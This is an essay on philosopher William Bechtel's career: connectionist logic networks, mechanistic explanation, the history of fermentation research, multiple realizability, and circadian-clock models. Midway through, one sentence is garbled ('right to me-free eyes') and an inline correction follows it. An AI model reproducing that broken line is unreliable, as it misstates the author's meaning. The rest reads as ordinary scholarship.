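# William Bechtel: his career in the philosophy of cognitive science and mechanistic explanation

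## Education, Georgia State University and the turn to cognitive science (to 1994)

William Bechtel (born 1951) is an American philosopher of science who writes about biology, neuroscience and cognitive science, which combines psychology, linguistics, computer science, neuroscience and philosophy to study the mind. He is best known for the view that biologists and psychologists explain things by describing mechanisms. A mechanism is a set of parts whose organized operations produce a phenomenon, as the chambers and valves of a heart together pump blood. Bechtel was at Northern Kentucky University by 1978 and at the University of Illinois at the Medical Center, in Chicago, by 1982. He then taught at Georgia State University in Atlanta until 1994 and at Washington University in St. Louis until 2002, when he moved to the University of California, San Diego, where he is now emeritus.

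### Quine, intentionality and laws

Bechtel earned a BA from Kenyon College in Ohio and a PhD from the University of Chicago in 1977. His thesis was *Intentionality and Quine's Epistemological Enterprise*, and his advisers were Manley Thompson, who had written on the American pragmatists, and Daniel Garber, a historian of early modern philosophy.

Intentionality is the property of being about something. A belief that there is milk in the fridge is about milk, even if there is none left. A puddle is not about anything. The term has nothing to do with doing things on purpose. Franz Brentano made the idea central to the philosophy of mind in 1874, and Roderick Chisholm later put it in linguistic terms, arguing that nobody can explain words like "believes" and "hopes" without using other words of the same family. Behaviourists, who wanted psychologists to talk only about observable behaviour,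 mostly tried to refute this by producing translations that avoided such words. The Harvard philosopher W. V. Quine was broadly a behaviourist himself, but as Thomas Simpson points out in *Brentano and Quine*, he unexpectedly agreed with Chisholm. He concluded that talk of beliefs, though useful in daily life, has no place in serious science. This is awkward for anyone with a theory of knowledge, since knowledge seems to be a matter of having the right beliefs.

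Quine's theory of knowledge was naturalistic. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Willard Van Orman Quine* explains that, on his view, philosophers have no standpoint outside science from which to judge it and, like scientists, must revise it while relying on it. Descartes wanted to know whether he could trust his senses before he trusted any science, whereas a follower of Quine uses experiments on vision to learn how eyes and brains turn patterns of light into mostly correct judgments of distance.

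Bechtel kept Quine's naturalism but took his tools from cognitive science rather than behaviourist psychology. He drew above all on Herbert Simon's work on how people search for solutions and how complex systems divide into nearly independent parts. In *Constructing a Philosophy of Science of Cognitive Science* (2009), Bechtel describes naturalistic philosophers as people who study science much as scientists study their own subjects, by reading journal articles, working in archives and observing laboratories. They can still tell scientists how to do better, but they base their advice on the record of actual sciences, so it could turn out to be wrong.

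His first articles stayed close to Quine's work. In *Observationality* (1978), Bechtel and Stiffler took up Quine's complaint that Thomas Kuhn and others were belittling the role of evidence. In *Indeterminacy and underdetermination* (1980), Bechtel asked whether two of Quine's claims are consistent. The first is that rival theories can fit all possible evidence equally well. The second is that rival translations of a language can also fit all possible evidence equally well, with no fact to settle which is right. He thanked Robert Richardson, among others, who later co-wrote *Discovering Complexity* (1993) with him.

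By 1982 Bechtel had turned to a different subject. He argued in *Two Common Errors in Explaining Biological and Psychological Phenomena* that philosophers can help scientists by identifying characteristic mistakes in their research. One such mistake is crediting a part of a complex system with a job that the part does not do by itself. For example, a car stops if someone cuts the fuel line, but the fuel line does not turn the wheels. In *Neural Hardware And The Presumed Autonomy Of Psychology*, presented to the Cognitive Science Society the same year, Bechtel and Ecanow took up the related question of whether psychologists can safely ignore the brain.

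The standard philosophical account of explanation, which Carl Hempel had worked out most fully, was of little help with such cases. It holds that we explain an event by deducing it from general laws and initial conditions. Bechtel's example is the pendulum. The law is T = 2π√(L/g), where T is the time of one full swing, L the length and g the acceleration due to gravity. If the initial condition is a length of 1 metre and g is 9.8 metres per second squared, we can deduce that a full swing lasts about 2.0 seconds.

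Psychologists have few laws like that, and they tend to call the ones they have "effects". The spacing effect, for example, is that people remember more when they spread their study over several sessions than when they cram it into one. One can deduce from it that a particular student who spaced her revision will probably do better, and the deduction has roughly the form Hempel wanted. But Bechtel, following Robert Cummins, argues that the spacing effect itself needs explaining. An explanation can therefore have the form the law-based account requires and still leave a psychologist as puzzled as before.

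### Two textbooks and a book on networks

In 1988, at Georgia State, Bechtel published two short textbooks, *Philosophy of Mind* and *Philosophy of Science*, both subtitled *An Overview for Cognitive Science*. He wrote them for psychologists, linguists and computer scientists with no training in philosophy. The volume on mind covers meaning, intentionality, the relation of mind to body, and functionalism, the view that a mental state is defined by what it does rather than what it is made of. The volume on science covers the logical positivists, who shaped the law-based account of explanation, their critics, and how one discipline's theories relate to another's. This last topic had practical importance for people who were trying to form a single field from half a dozen departments.

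His own research had meanwhile turned to connectionism, which models thought with neural networks that store knowledge in the strengths of the connections between simple units. In 1985 he published a paper on whether computers can bear responsibility for decisions and another, in the journal *Behaviorism*, on whether the new networks belonged with cognitive psychology or with the older doctrine that thinking is the association of ideas. He then collaborated with Adele Abrahamsen, a psychologist who had worked on how children acquire language, on *Connectionism and the Mind* (1991). The book was a primer that mostly required no mathematics beyond algebra, followed by a review of the debate between connectionists and those who modelled thought as the manipulation of symbols. For the second edition, in 2002, they added four chapters on newer work, including robots and the brain, and cut the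 final chapter of predictions, some of which they acknowledged were wrong.

A single unit is the easiest place to see what a network does. Suppose the unit receives activations of 1, 0 and 1 from three other units, over connections with weights 0.5, 0.8 and −0.4, and the right answer for this input is 1.

1. The unit multiplies each input by its weight and adds up the results: 0.5 + 0 − 0.4 = 0.1.
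2. It passes the sum through an S-shaped curve, 1/(1 + e^(−sum)), which keeps every activation between 0 and 1. Here the output is 0.525.
3. The error is the target minus the output: 1 − 0.525 = 0.475.
4. The learning procedure multiplies the error by the slope of the curve at that point (0.525 × 0.475, or about 0.249), which gives a correction of 0.118.
5. Each weight then changes by the correction times its own input, times a learning rate, here set at 1. The weights become 0.618, 0.8 and −0.282. The middle one stays put because its input was 0 and it had no part in the mistake.

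Given the same input again, the unit now produces 0.58 instead of 0.525. Training consists of thousands of these small adjustments over many examples.

Most interesting tasks also need "hidden" units between input and output. A network without them cannot learn even the rule "one or the other but not both". The correct activation for a hidden unit isn't known in advance, so its error can't be measured directly. Backpropagation, the method Bechtel used, solves this by sending corrections backwards from the output units. If a hidden unit feeds our output unit over a weight of 0.6, the share passed back to it is 0.6 × 0.118, or about 0.071. The procedure adds up these shares from all the output units, multiplies the sum by the slope of the hidden unit's own curve, and adjusts the unit's incoming weights as before.

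### Does reasoning need sentences in the head?

Jerry Fodor, a philosopher, and Zenon Pylyshyn, a psychologist, objected that connectionist networks contain no rules or sentences. They argued in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988) that thought is systematic. Anyone who can think that Mary loved the florist, for example, can also think that the florist loved Mary. This is no surprise if the mind builds thoughts out of reusable parts by something like grammar, since the same parts and the same rule produce both thoughts. In a network that merely associates patterns, it would be an accident. Connectionists therefore faced a dilemma, because networks without such a grammar could not explain systematicity, and networks with one would just be a new kind of hardware for running the old symbolic theory.

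Most connectionists answered that the structure is present in their networks in some disguised form. Bechtel instead granted that syntax explains systematicity, but located the syntax outside the head. In *Natural Deduction in Connectionist Systems* (1994), he uses the example of long multiplication. To multiply 343 by 822, most of us write one number under the other and then need to know only simple products, such as 2 × 3 and 2 × 4, and where to write the answers. The page keeps a record of the intermediate results, and their layout provides the structure. Natural language, whether spoken, written or rehearsed silently, might support reasoning in the same way.

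Teaching had pushed him this way. Students in his elementary logic course kept confusing *modus ponens* (if p then q; p; therefore q) with the fallacy of affirming the consequent (if p then q; q; therefore p). Lectures on the difference did not correct this, but practice did. The students began by matching arguments against written templates and eventually no longer needed to. This looked to Bechtel more like learning to see a pattern than consulting a rule they had always known. He also suspected that he was "confabulating" when he gave students reasons for each step of a proof, because he just saw what to do next.

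Bechtel and Abrahamsen had already included two small networks in the 1991 book. One classified simple arguments by form and validity. After training on 384 arguments, it classified 161 of 192 new ones correctly. The other filled in a missing premise or conclusion and was correct in 125 of 128 new cases, but it did much worse at identifying an argument's form and validity.

The 1994 network had the harder task of building a proof line by line. Given "if A then B", "if B then C" and "A", for example, it had to derive B, then C, then "C or D". Bechtel used fourteen such patterns, each with the premises in three orders and the letters A to D assigned in all 24 ways, which made 1,008 proofs. He trained the network on 756 and held back 252. Thirteen units encoded each line: five for each side of the connective (the four letters and a negation sign) and three for "and", "or" and "if". The input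 layer had 104 units, enough for eight lines, and fed 20 hidden units, which fed 13 output units for the next line. On each pass the network received the premises, the desired conclusion and the lines derived so far, so the input layer did the job of the paper on which a person would write out the proof.

After 500 rounds of training, the network made no mistakes on the proofs used to train it. On new proofs, it got 767 of 936 lines right, or 81.9%. All its errors were in the letters, not the connectives or negation signs, and counting the most active letter as its answer raises the score to 90.5%. A larger version, also trained with negated letters, scored 78.6% on six new patterns of proof, though these recombined familiar kinds of step. Bechtel remarks that many students do no better.

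These scores are for single lines, however, and Bechtel always supplied the correct previous line, whatever the network had produced, so its errors did not carry over to later lines. Proofs in the test set needed an average of 3.7 new lines. If the errors had been randomly distributed, the network would have got somewhat under half of the proofs entirely right. They were not, so the true figure was probably higher.

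The clustering of the errors can be read as evidence for either side. In four similar patterns, the network failed in 14 of the 24 cases where the letter due on the first new line was D, but it never failed when the premises came in one particular order. Bechtel takes such regular errors as a sign that the network had learned general patterns of inference, a few of them wrong. Fodor and Pylyshyn could fairly reply that a mind with a rule for "if p then q" would apply it whether or not q was D, and wherever q stood on the page. Bechtel himself doubted that the network could cope with a fifth letter, E, and it could not handle nested sentences or proofs by contradiction.

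The philosopher John Nolt, commenting on an early version in 1993, showed that three tricks based only on the position of the premises would solve every problem in the set without logic. Bechtel defeated those tricks by shuffling the premises and adding more patterns, but he thought it would be very hard to look for others in the network's weights. Researchers later examined the inside of a network trained on the 1991 logic problems. István Berkeley, in *What the #$\*%! is a Subsymbol?*, thought their results could answer empirically what such networks represent internally.

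Bechtel responded to the charge that he had merely built new hardware for the symbolic theory by arguing that only the input and output layers contain symbols. The layers between them contain weights and activations, and he saw no reason to expect these to match, step for step, the application of rules to inner sentences. He accepted that the network follows rules, provided that the network as a whole follows them and applies them to symbols outside it. He concluded that a system that can only recognize patterns can learn to construct proofs if it has structured symbols to work on, and therefore that skill in logic does not prove that there is a language of thought.

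As an existence proof for a small corner of logic this seems right to me-free eyes and modest enough.

(Correction: the sentence just above is garbled. It should read: "As an existence proof for a small corner of logic, the argument holds.")

It is weaker as a general answer to Fodor and Pylyshyn, who also held that animals without language think systematically. An animal that can represent one rival as chasing another can presumably represent the reverse, even though it has no written sentences or inner speech to use.

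Bechtel had done the research on a grant from Georgia State. By the time the article appeared in 1994, his address was the Philosophy-Neuroscience-Psychology Program at Washington University in St. Louis.

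## Explaining by mechanisms: Robert Richardson and the Washington University years (1993 to 2002)

Bechtel and Robert C. Richardson published *Discovering Complexity* in 1993, shortly before Bechtel moved to St. Louis. It is the book philosophers of science know Bechtel for best. Richardson, a philosopher at the University of Cincinnati, later published *Evolutionary Psychology as Maladapted Psychology* (2007). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) places both men in the Conceptual Foundations of Science program at the University of Chicago in the 1970s, and links the new mechanists' habit of arguing from detailed historical cases to such programs.

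The book is about how scientists find an explanation when they know what a system does but have little idea how it does it. Earlier philosophers had mostly not asked this question. Hans Reichenbach, a leading figure in logical empiricism, held that only the testing of ideas follows rules, and Karl Popper left the question of how people come up with ideas to psychologists. In their opening chapter, *Cognitive Strategies and Scientific Discovery*, Bechtel and Richardson draw on psychology and treat discovery as a kind of problem-solving, which Herbert Simon and others had already studied in some detail.

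### A first guess about how things work

Simon's standard example was chess. A game of 60 moves with 30 legal choices at each has 30^60 possible paths, or roughly 10^88, which is too many for anyone to check. Players instead use heuristics, which are rules of thumb that shorten a search by assuming something about what the answer looks like. A heuristic fails wherever its assumption is false. For instance, the computer program BACON rediscovered Boyle's law from Boyle's own data by looking for simple mathematical relationships from a list, but it could not find a law whose form was not on that list.

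According to Bechtel and Richardson, biologists and psychologists rely on two heuristics in particular, decomposition and localization. In decomposition, they assume that a system's behavior is the product of a few simpler operations that hardly affect one another. In localization, they assign each operation to the part that performs it, though that part may be spread over several places. The crudest version, direct localization, assigns the whole job to a single part, as when someone says that the back of the brain is responsible for vision. Complex localization divides the job among several parts, usually in a sequence. Scientists tend to start with direct localization because it is easy to think about, and complicate it when it fails.

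Bechtel and Richardson use a genetics example from Richard Lewontin to show how much the assumption of independence simplifies a problem. Suppose we want to predict a population's genetic make-up for ten genes that each come in two versions. If the genes are inherited independently, we need ten numbers, one frequency for each gene. If some versions tend to be inherited together, we need the frequency of every combination. There are 2^10 = 1,024 combinations, and because their frequencies must add up to 1, we need 1,023 numbers. People reason badly about more than a few interacting variables, so it makes sense to try assuming independence first.

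Simon thought that most complex systems are "nearly decomposable", meaning that the interactions within each part matter more than the interactions between parts. He defended this with a story about two watchmakers whose customers keep interrupting them. Both make watches of 1,000 parts. One builds stable units of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger unit, and joins ten of those into a watch. The other's watch falls apart if he is interrupted before finishing it. If there is a 1% chance of an interruption each time a part is added, the first finishes a ten-part unit without interruption about 90% of the time, while the second finishes a watch about once in 23,000 attempts. Simon argued that evolution would favour systems built from stable units for the same reason.

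Bechtel and Richardson accept that complex systems might arise this way, but not that they stay this way. Richard Levins and William Wimsatt had pointed out that parts that have come together can then specialize and grow dependent on each other. The ancestors of mitochondria, which release energy in our cells, once lived on their own, but no one could now understand a mitochondrion without considering the cell around it. Bechtel and Richardson call a system "integrated" when its organization determines what the parts themselves do. Researchers can't tell in advance whether a system is integrated, so they assume that it isn't and see how far they get.

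To explain how a system works, researchers need to find out what its parts do, which is hard when the system is running smoothly. Experimenters can damage or block a part and see what goes wrong, or stimulate it and see what increases. Both methods can lead to the mistake Bechtel had warned of in 1982, inferring a part's function directly from the effect of interfering with it. In an example from the psychologist Richard Gregory, a radio hums when a resistor is removed, but this does not mean that the resistor's function is to suppress humming.

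Theorists can also start by guessing which operations would produce the behaviour and then look for parts that perform them. In 1842 Justus Liebig worked out a complete scheme of animal nutrition from the chemical composition of food and waste. Since food is more complex than waste, he assumed that animals only break substances down. The scheme fitted his data, but Claude Bernard later showed that animals also build substances up. Scientists can use each method to catch some of the other's errors, though even those who use both can still be wrong for a long time.

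### Fermentation: from one enzyme to a cycle

Biochemists were wrong for decades about how yeast turns sugar into alcohol. Bechtel and Richardson devote a chapter to the case, and Bechtel had already followed its later stages closely in *Building Interlevel Theories* (1986).

Theodor Schwann and Louis Pasteur had argued that only living cells could ferment sugar. In 1897 Eduard Buchner pressed the juice out of ground-up yeast, added sugar as a preservative, and noticed bubbles of gas. The juice was fermenting without living cells. He attributed fermentation to a single enzyme, "zymase", which is a pure case of direct localization. Buchner had doubts about whether zymase belonged with the known enzymes, because those only split substances by adding water, and fermentation seemed to involve more.

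Fermentation in the juice slowed sharply after a few minutes. In 1906 Arthur Harden and William Young showed that zymase needed a helper, or "coenzyme", that survived heating. They also found that adding phosphate produced a burst of fermentation, with extra carbon dioxide in proportion to the phosphate added. A single enzyme could not account for these results, so researchers began trying to explain fermentation as a series of reactions.

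They looked for the links in the series with a plausible test. If a substance is a stage on the way from sugar to alcohol, yeast should ferment it at least as fast as it ferments sugar. Harden and Young had found that the added phosphate ended up in hexosediphosphate, a six-carbon sugar with two phosphate groups attached. Hexosediphosphate fermented very slowly in their extracts, so in 1908 they ruled it out as a stage and treated it as a by-product.

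The most widely accepted series, which Carl Neuberg and Johannes Kerb proposed shortly before the First World War, therefore had no phosphate in it. It went roughly as follows:

1. Glucose, which has six carbon atoms, splits into two molecules of methylglyoxal, with three each.
2. Methylglyoxal becomes pyruvic acid, which also has three.
3. Pyruvic acid gives off one carbon atom as carbon dioxide, leaving acetaldehyde, which has two.
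4. Acetaldehyde becomes alcohol by taking up hydrogen, while another molecule of methylglyoxal becomes pyruvic acid.

This scheme is a complex localization, with several operations in place of one, and its carbon atoms balance. But yeast could not ferment methylglyoxal either. Researchers dismissed this as an artifact of adding the substance from outside, although they had treated the same kind of failure as evidence against hexosediphosphate. The scheme remained highly regarded for twenty years.

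The solution came from research on muscle, which breaks down sugar to lactic acid by nearly the same reactions. Gustav Embden knew that working muscles release phosphoric acid. He found that muscle juice produced equal numbers of lactic acid and phosphoric acid molecules, which suggested that both came from the same substance. When he added Harden and Young's discarded hexosediphosphate, the juice made more lactic acid. By 1933 he had proposed a new series of reactions in which hexosediphosphate splits into two three-carbon molecules, each with its own phosphate group. Other researchers had already found some of the compounds in this series but had taken them for side-products. Bechtel adds that Embden's original clue is now explained differently, because most of the phosphoric acid from a working muscle comes from phosphocreatine and ATP, which chemists discovered only in the late 1920s.

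Those two compounds also explained what the phosphate was for. Einar Lundsgaard found that frog muscles poisoned with iodoacetate could still contract without producing lactic acid, but used up phosphocreatine, so the breakdown of sugar was not the immediate source of the muscle's energy. Otto Meyerhof and Karl Lohmann proposed in 1932 that phosphate groups carry energy from one reaction to another. The breakdown of ATP supplies the energy to make phosphocreatine, and the breakdown of sugar supplies the energy to make ATP again. When a critic complained that Meyerhof talked about "coupled" reactions without writing balanced equations for them, Meyerhof replied that he was being vague on purpose, because nobody yet knew enough to be exact.

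The equations followed within a few years. In 1937 Dorothy Needham noticed that muscle extracts made more phosphocreatine for each molecule of lactic acid than the one known transfer of phosphate could account for, and argued that there must be a second transfer. She and a colleague confirmed it the same year. Yeast needs this second transfer to gain ATP from glucose. A cell uses two molecules of ATP to start breaking down each molecule of glucose, which then splits in two. If each half produced only one ATP, the cell would gain nothing. Each half produces two, so the cell has a net gain of two.

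So the first steps depend on ATP, which the later steps produce. Hydrogen moves in a similar loop. Another coenzyme, NAD, picks up hydrogen in the middle of the series and gives it up in the final step, and can then pick up more. If we block the final step, NAD stays loaded and the middle of the series stops too. This is what Bechtel and Richardson mean by an integrated system. It also shows what was wrong with the common-sense test. Hexosediphosphate is a stage in fermentation, but it fermented slowly because making the extract had destroyed enzymes that the rest of the system needed.

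The case supports their account, but it also shows that the heuristics can mislead. Without decades of work on separate enzymes and compounds, Embden and Meyerhof would have had nothing to put together. But the assumption of a simple chain kept the right compound out of the accepted scheme for about a quarter of a century, even though the evidence against that scheme existed from the start. Bechtel concluded in 1986 that the search for parts had not been enough to reveal the organization. Embden and Meyerhof saw it because they asked what the chemistry did for a working muscle and were willing to guess beyond their evidence.

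Bechtel and Richardson themselves raise the worry that they chose cases that suited them. They answer that a historian should use a heuristic for which there is independent psychological evidence. Miriam Solomon did this when she explained why geologists who had worked in the southern hemisphere were readier to accept continental drift, since psychologists had shown in experiments that people give extra weight to what they have seen for themselves. Bechtel and Richardson concede that decomposition and localization lack experimental support of that kind. Their histories are good evidence that scientists often work this way, but weaker evidence that they do so because of how the human mind works.

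### The other new mechanists

In 1993 few philosophers of science thought that mechanisms were central to explanation in biology, according to Penguin Random House's description of the 2010 reissue of *Discovering Complexity*. Most still thought in terms of laws. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry calls the book the "earliest clear statement" of what became known as the new mechanism.

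Two later papers did more to define the word "mechanism". Stuart Glennan, who had also studied at Chicago, wrote in 1996 that a mechanism produces a behaviour through the interaction of parts "according to direct causal laws". Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver, in *Thinking about Mechanisms* (2000), described mechanisms as entities and activities that are "productive of regular changes" from start or set-up to termination conditions. Glennan was interested mainly in causation and kept a role for laws, while Machamer, Darden and Craver emphasised activities such as pushing and binding instead. Bechtel and Richardson had been asking how scientists find mechanisms, and Bechtel published his own much-quoted definition, with Adele Abrahamsen, only in 2005.

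Fermentation fits each of these definitions a little awkwardly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Glennan required that one could in principle remove a part and study its properties elsewhere. This works for a single enzyme in a test tube, but the same sort of test misled people about hexosediphosphate. A change "from start to termination" describes the path from sugar to alcohol well enough, but leaves the cycling of ATP and NAD in the background.

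Michael Silberstein and Anthony Chemero later raised a related difficulty for mechanists in general. In *Constraints on localization and decomposition as explanatory strategies in the biological sciences*, they argue that decomposition and localization define mechanistic explanation, and that some explanations in systems neuroscience use neither. Mechanists must then either broaden their notion of a mechanism or admit exceptions. Bechtel and Richardson had already broadened it in 1993. Their ninth chapter deals with neural networks and gene regulation, and ends with a section on mechanistic explanations "without functional decomposition and localization". This broader notion accommodates the counterexamples but makes it harder to say what would not count as a mechanism.

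### St. Louis

At Washington University, Bechtel joined a department chaired by Roger Gibson, a leading authority on Quine, the subject of Bechtel's thesis. Gibson had obtained the large grant from the James S. McDonnell Foundation that led to the Philosophy-Neuroscience-Psychology program (Washington University in St. Louis, 2016). Bechtel served as the program's assistant director and then its director, and he succeeded Gibson as department chair, serving from 1999 to 2002. The program still awards its own PhD. Its core faculty are in philosophy, and psychologists and neuroscientists also teach in it.

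Neurotree's *William Bechtel* lists four doctoral students from these years. Chris Eliasmith, who finished in 2000, later led the group at the University of Waterloo that built Spaun, a simulated brain of 2.5 million neurons that can recognize handwritten digits, remember lists and write its answers with a simulated arm. Pete Mandik, who also finished in 2000, became known for his work on consciousness. William Schonbein finished in 2002 and Daniel Weiskopf in 2003. Weiskopf later argued, against Bechtel's general view, that a good model in psychology can explain a mental capacity without describing the mechanism behind it.

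Bechtel edited the journal *Philosophical Psychology* for thirty years. He also edited *A Companion to Cognitive Science* (1998) with George Graham, and *Philosophy and the Neurosciences* (2001) with Mandik, Jennifer Mundale and Robert Stufflebeam, all former graduate students. He lists himself as president of the Society for Philosophy and Psychology and the Society for Machines and Mentality (both 1995–96), the Southern Society for Philosophy and Psychology (1996–97) and the Central States Philosophical Association (1999–2000). He later chaired the Cognitive Science Society, in 2007–08.

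### Are human and octopus hunger the same thing?

In work with Mundale, he also argued against multiple realizability, the claim that physically different systems can have the same mental state. It was one of the most widely held views in the philosophy of mind. Hilary Putnam had argued for it in 1967 using the example of hunger. An octopus and a person can both be hungry, but their brains are very different, so it seems hunger can't be identical to any one kind of brain state. Many philosophers concluded that psychologists could safely ignore the brain, but Bechtel had doubted this since at least 1982.

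Bechtel and Mundale replied in *Multiple Realizability Revisited* (1999) that people who map brains do not work as if Putnam were right. In 1909 Korbinian Brodmann divided the human cortex into numbered areas according to the types and layers of cells he saw under the microscope. He did the same for other mammals, and gave the same number to areas he thought corresponded. Later researchers also used evidence of what each area does. Much of what they know about the human visual system began with experiments on monkeys, whose brains would be a poor guide to ours if each species realized the same mental abilities in its own way.

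Bechtel and Mundale argue that the claim had seemed so obvious because philosophers had sorted mental states coarsely and brain states finely. Octopuses and people look for food and eat it in very different ways, and we have to ignore these differences to say that they are in the same mental state when they are hungry. If we sorted brain states just as coarsely, we might find that they had a brain state in common too. If we sorted both finely, we would have two kinds of hunger and two kinds of brain state, and still no case of one mental state with two physical bases.

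Sungsu Kim objected in 2002 that this was the wrong sort of evidence. Monkeys and humans inherited their visual areas from a common ancestor, so we would expect the areas to be alike. Kim argued that we should instead test multiple realizability by looking at abilities that evolved separately in different lineages and checking whether the same kind of brain state evolved each time. Mark Couch defended Bechtel and Mundale in 2004, arguing that evidence from related species does count against multiple realizability.

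Couch seems right about mammals. Philosophers had often written as if multiple realization were common, even between people, and the success of brain maps is a good reason to doubt that. But Putnam's example was the octopus, whose ancestors split from ours more than 500 million years ago, and a map of the monkey cortex can't establish what happens in an octopus's brain. For the octopus, Bechtel and Mundale have to rely on their point about coarse and fine sorting, which shows that Putnam's example is unproven, not that it is false. They confined their conclusion to living things, so it leaves open whether a computer could share a mental state with us.

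## San Diego: cells, minds and body clocks (2002 to the present)

In 2002 Bechtel moved to the University of California, San Diego, where Patricia and Paul Churchland had been using neuroscience to do philosophy since 1984. In his first winter there he taught a course on mechanism, in which he asked students "What, exactly, is a mechanism?" and what would count as an adequate description of one (Bechtel 2003, *Topics in the Philosophy of Science*). UC San Diego's *Philosophy* catalog lists him as a Distinguished Professor in 2023–24 and as emeritus in 2025–26, so he retired between those editions. The newest entry on his own list of publications is from 2025.

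### What a mechanism is

Bechtel and Abrahamsen answered the question in *Explanation* (2005), defining a mechanism as "a structure performing a function in virtue of its component parts", the operations of those parts, and their organization. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists this among the three most commonly cited definitions.

They chose the word "operation" because it draws attention to the things involved. When a chamber of the heart contracts, the chamber acts and the blood moves. The parts that count are those that help produce what we are trying to explain. We could cut a heart into small cubes, but no cube does anything that would help explain pumping.

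Bechtel and Abrahamsen also insist that an explanation is something a person produces by representing a mechanism and reasoning about it, so it can be wrong. The mechanism does not explain anything by itself, since hearts pumped blood long before anyone knew how.

On the law-based account, an explanation is represented in sentences, and logic is used to derive the event from the laws. Biologists, however, often read a paper's abstract and then go straight to the figures. A diagram can show where parts are by its layout and the order of events with arrows, whereas a text has to describe one thing after another. But a diagram doesn't move, so the reader has to imagine each part working. The psychologist Mary Hegarty recorded people's eye movements and reaction times while they solved problems about pulleys. They worked through the pulleys one at a time, although real pulleys all move together,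 and found it much harder to reason backwards through the system than forwards. Bechtel and Abrahamsen conclude that people understand mechanisms by simulating them mentally, and that they lose track when many parts affect one another at once. Engineers and scientists then use scale models or computers.

Discovery also differs, because someone looking for a mechanism, unlike someone looking for a law, knows to look for the parts, what each one does, and how they fit together. Bechtel and Abrahamsen add that tests of mechanisms are more informative, because researchers usually test one component at a time and a failure shows them what to revise. They admit that two different mechanisms can still yield the same predictions. The history of fermentation suggests even more caution about such tests, since hexosediphosphate failed one.

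The last difference concerns generality. A law covers everything that meets its conditions. Biologists instead work out a mechanism in one convenient case, such as the squid's giant axon, which is large enough to study easily, or cow hearts, which slaughterhouses can supply. Then they check how far other cases resemble it. Nelson Goodman had objected that any two things are alike in infinitely many ways, and Bechtel and Abrahamsen can only answer that scientists seem to know which similarities matter. Bechtel later gave a better answer by appealing to common descent. If two species inherited a mechanism from the same ancestor, we have reason to expect it to work in much the same way in both.

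### Cells and minds

In *Discovering Cell Mechanisms* (2006), Bechtel applied this account to the founding of modern cell biology. He argues that between 1940 and 1970 cell biologists explained the life of the cell by discovering its working parts and linking them to what they do. With electron microscopes they could see structures that had been too small to see before, and with centrifuges they could separate the contents of broken cells and find which chemical reactions took place in which fraction. Bechtel also follows the societies and journals these scientists founded, since their work belonged neither to biochemistry nor to the older study of cells under the microscope.

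One case Bechtel discussed in this period is the Golgi apparatus, a stack of membranes that nineteenth-century microscopists saw in stained cells. Many biologists suspected that the stain had created it. In 1949 Albert Claude and George Palade supported this suspicion by making similar-looking structures out of materials much like those in the stains. According to Bechtel and Abrahamsen, Palade later settled the question in favor of the structure's existence by showing that newly made proteins travel to the Golgi region, where the cell concentrates them into packets for export. Serious researchers stopped doubting that the structure existed once they knew its function.

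Bechtel concludes from such cases that scientists judge a new technique partly by whether its results fit a plausible mechanism. They probably do, but the practice is risky because a result can fit a plausible mechanism that is wrong. The Golgi case avoids this problem because Palade could follow the proteins without relying on the old stains.

In his next book, *Mental Mechanisms* (2008), Bechtel argues that psychologists and neuroscientists also look for mechanisms, but ones that process information. The operations in these mechanisms change representations, such as the brain's record of what is in front of the eyes, whereas an enzyme in yeast turns one substance into another.

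The book's chapter on vision starts with the striate cortex, at the back of the brain. Injuries there cause blindness, so researchers concluded that this is where we see. From the late 1950s David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded from single cells in the area and found that many respond to a line or edge at a particular angle. Seeing a face takes much more than detecting edges, so the rest of the work had to happen elsewhere. Researchers later found areas further forward that respond to motion, colour or shape. In 1982 Leslie Ungerleider and Mortimer Mishkin proposed that one pathway identifies objects and another locates them. Like the biochemists, these researchers first assigned the whole job to one part and then divided it among several. They also found that most of the connections between visual areas run in both directions, so vision, too, involves more than a simple sequence of steps.

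Bechtel did not think this work would make psychology redundant. An account of the cells in the striate cortex explains how they detect edges, but finding out what a person can recognize, and in what conditions, requires studying whole people. So Bechtel could reject multiple realizability, as he and Mundale had, and still defend psychology as a science with its own work to do. He devoted the last chapter to whether a mechanistic view of the mind leaves room for freedom and dignity.

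### A clock in a fruit fly

For about a decade after 2006, Bechtel studied the mechanisms behind circadian rhythms, which are biological cycles of about 24 hours. Human body temperature, for example, rises and falls by about 1°C a day. These mechanisms run without being started. Biologists often describe mechanisms as waiting for a trigger, as when glucose arrives and the reactions begin, but living things have to keep working to stay alive. To show that a rhythm comes from inside the organism, researchers remove light and every other clue to the time and check that the rhythm continues.

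Bechtel and Abrahamsen, in *Thinking Dynamically About Biological Mechanisms* (2013), follow the research on fruit flies. In 1971 Ronald Konopka and Seymour Benzer described mutant flies with short days, long days or no daily rhythm at all, and traced all three defects to one gene, *period*, or *per*. In 1990 Paul Hardin, Jeffrey Hall and Michael Rosbash showed that the gene's messenger RNA, the copy from which the cell makes the protein, rises and falls daily. So does the protein, PER, some hours later. Bechtel and Abrahamsen put the delay at about eight hours, though Bechtel (2018), in *Explaining Features of Fine Grained Phenomena*, puts it at about four. Hardin and his colleagues proposed a loop:

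1. The cell copies *per* into messenger RNA.
2. It uses the RNA to make PER.
3. PER enters the nucleus and suppresses the copying of *per*.
4. The PER breaks down, and copying picks up again.

The loop could oscillate, or it could settle at a steady level, with the cell making PER exactly as fast as it destroys it. The outcome depends on how long the delays are and how sharply PER cuts off production. Nobody can work that out by running through these steps in their head, which makes oscillation seem inevitable. Bechtel and Abrahamsen therefore argue that researchers who have taken a mechanism apart must put it back together in a mathematical model, with terms that stand for its actual parts and operations. They call the result a dynamic mechanistic explanation.

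In 1965, Brian Goodwin had written equations for a loop of this general kind, in which n is the number of repressor molecules that must act together to shut the gene down. Goodwin thought an n of 2 or 3 would be enough for lasting oscillations, but J. S. Griffith showed in 1968 that n had to be above 8 (Bechtel and Abrahamsen give 9), which biologists considered unrealistic.

Albert Goldbeter adapted the approach to the fly in 1995. His equation for the messenger RNA is:

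dM/dt = v_s × K_I^n / (K_I^n + P_N^n) − v_m × M / (K_m + M)

M is the amount of messenger RNA, and dM/dt is the rate at which it changes. The first term is the rate of production, which has a maximum of v_s. P_N is the amount of PER in the nucleus, and K_I is the amount of PER that reduces production to half its maximum. The number n, which Goldbeter set to 4, determines how sharply production falls as PER increases. With that value, production is at 94% of its maximum when P_N is half of K_I, 50% when P_N equals K_I, and 6% when P_N is twice K_I.

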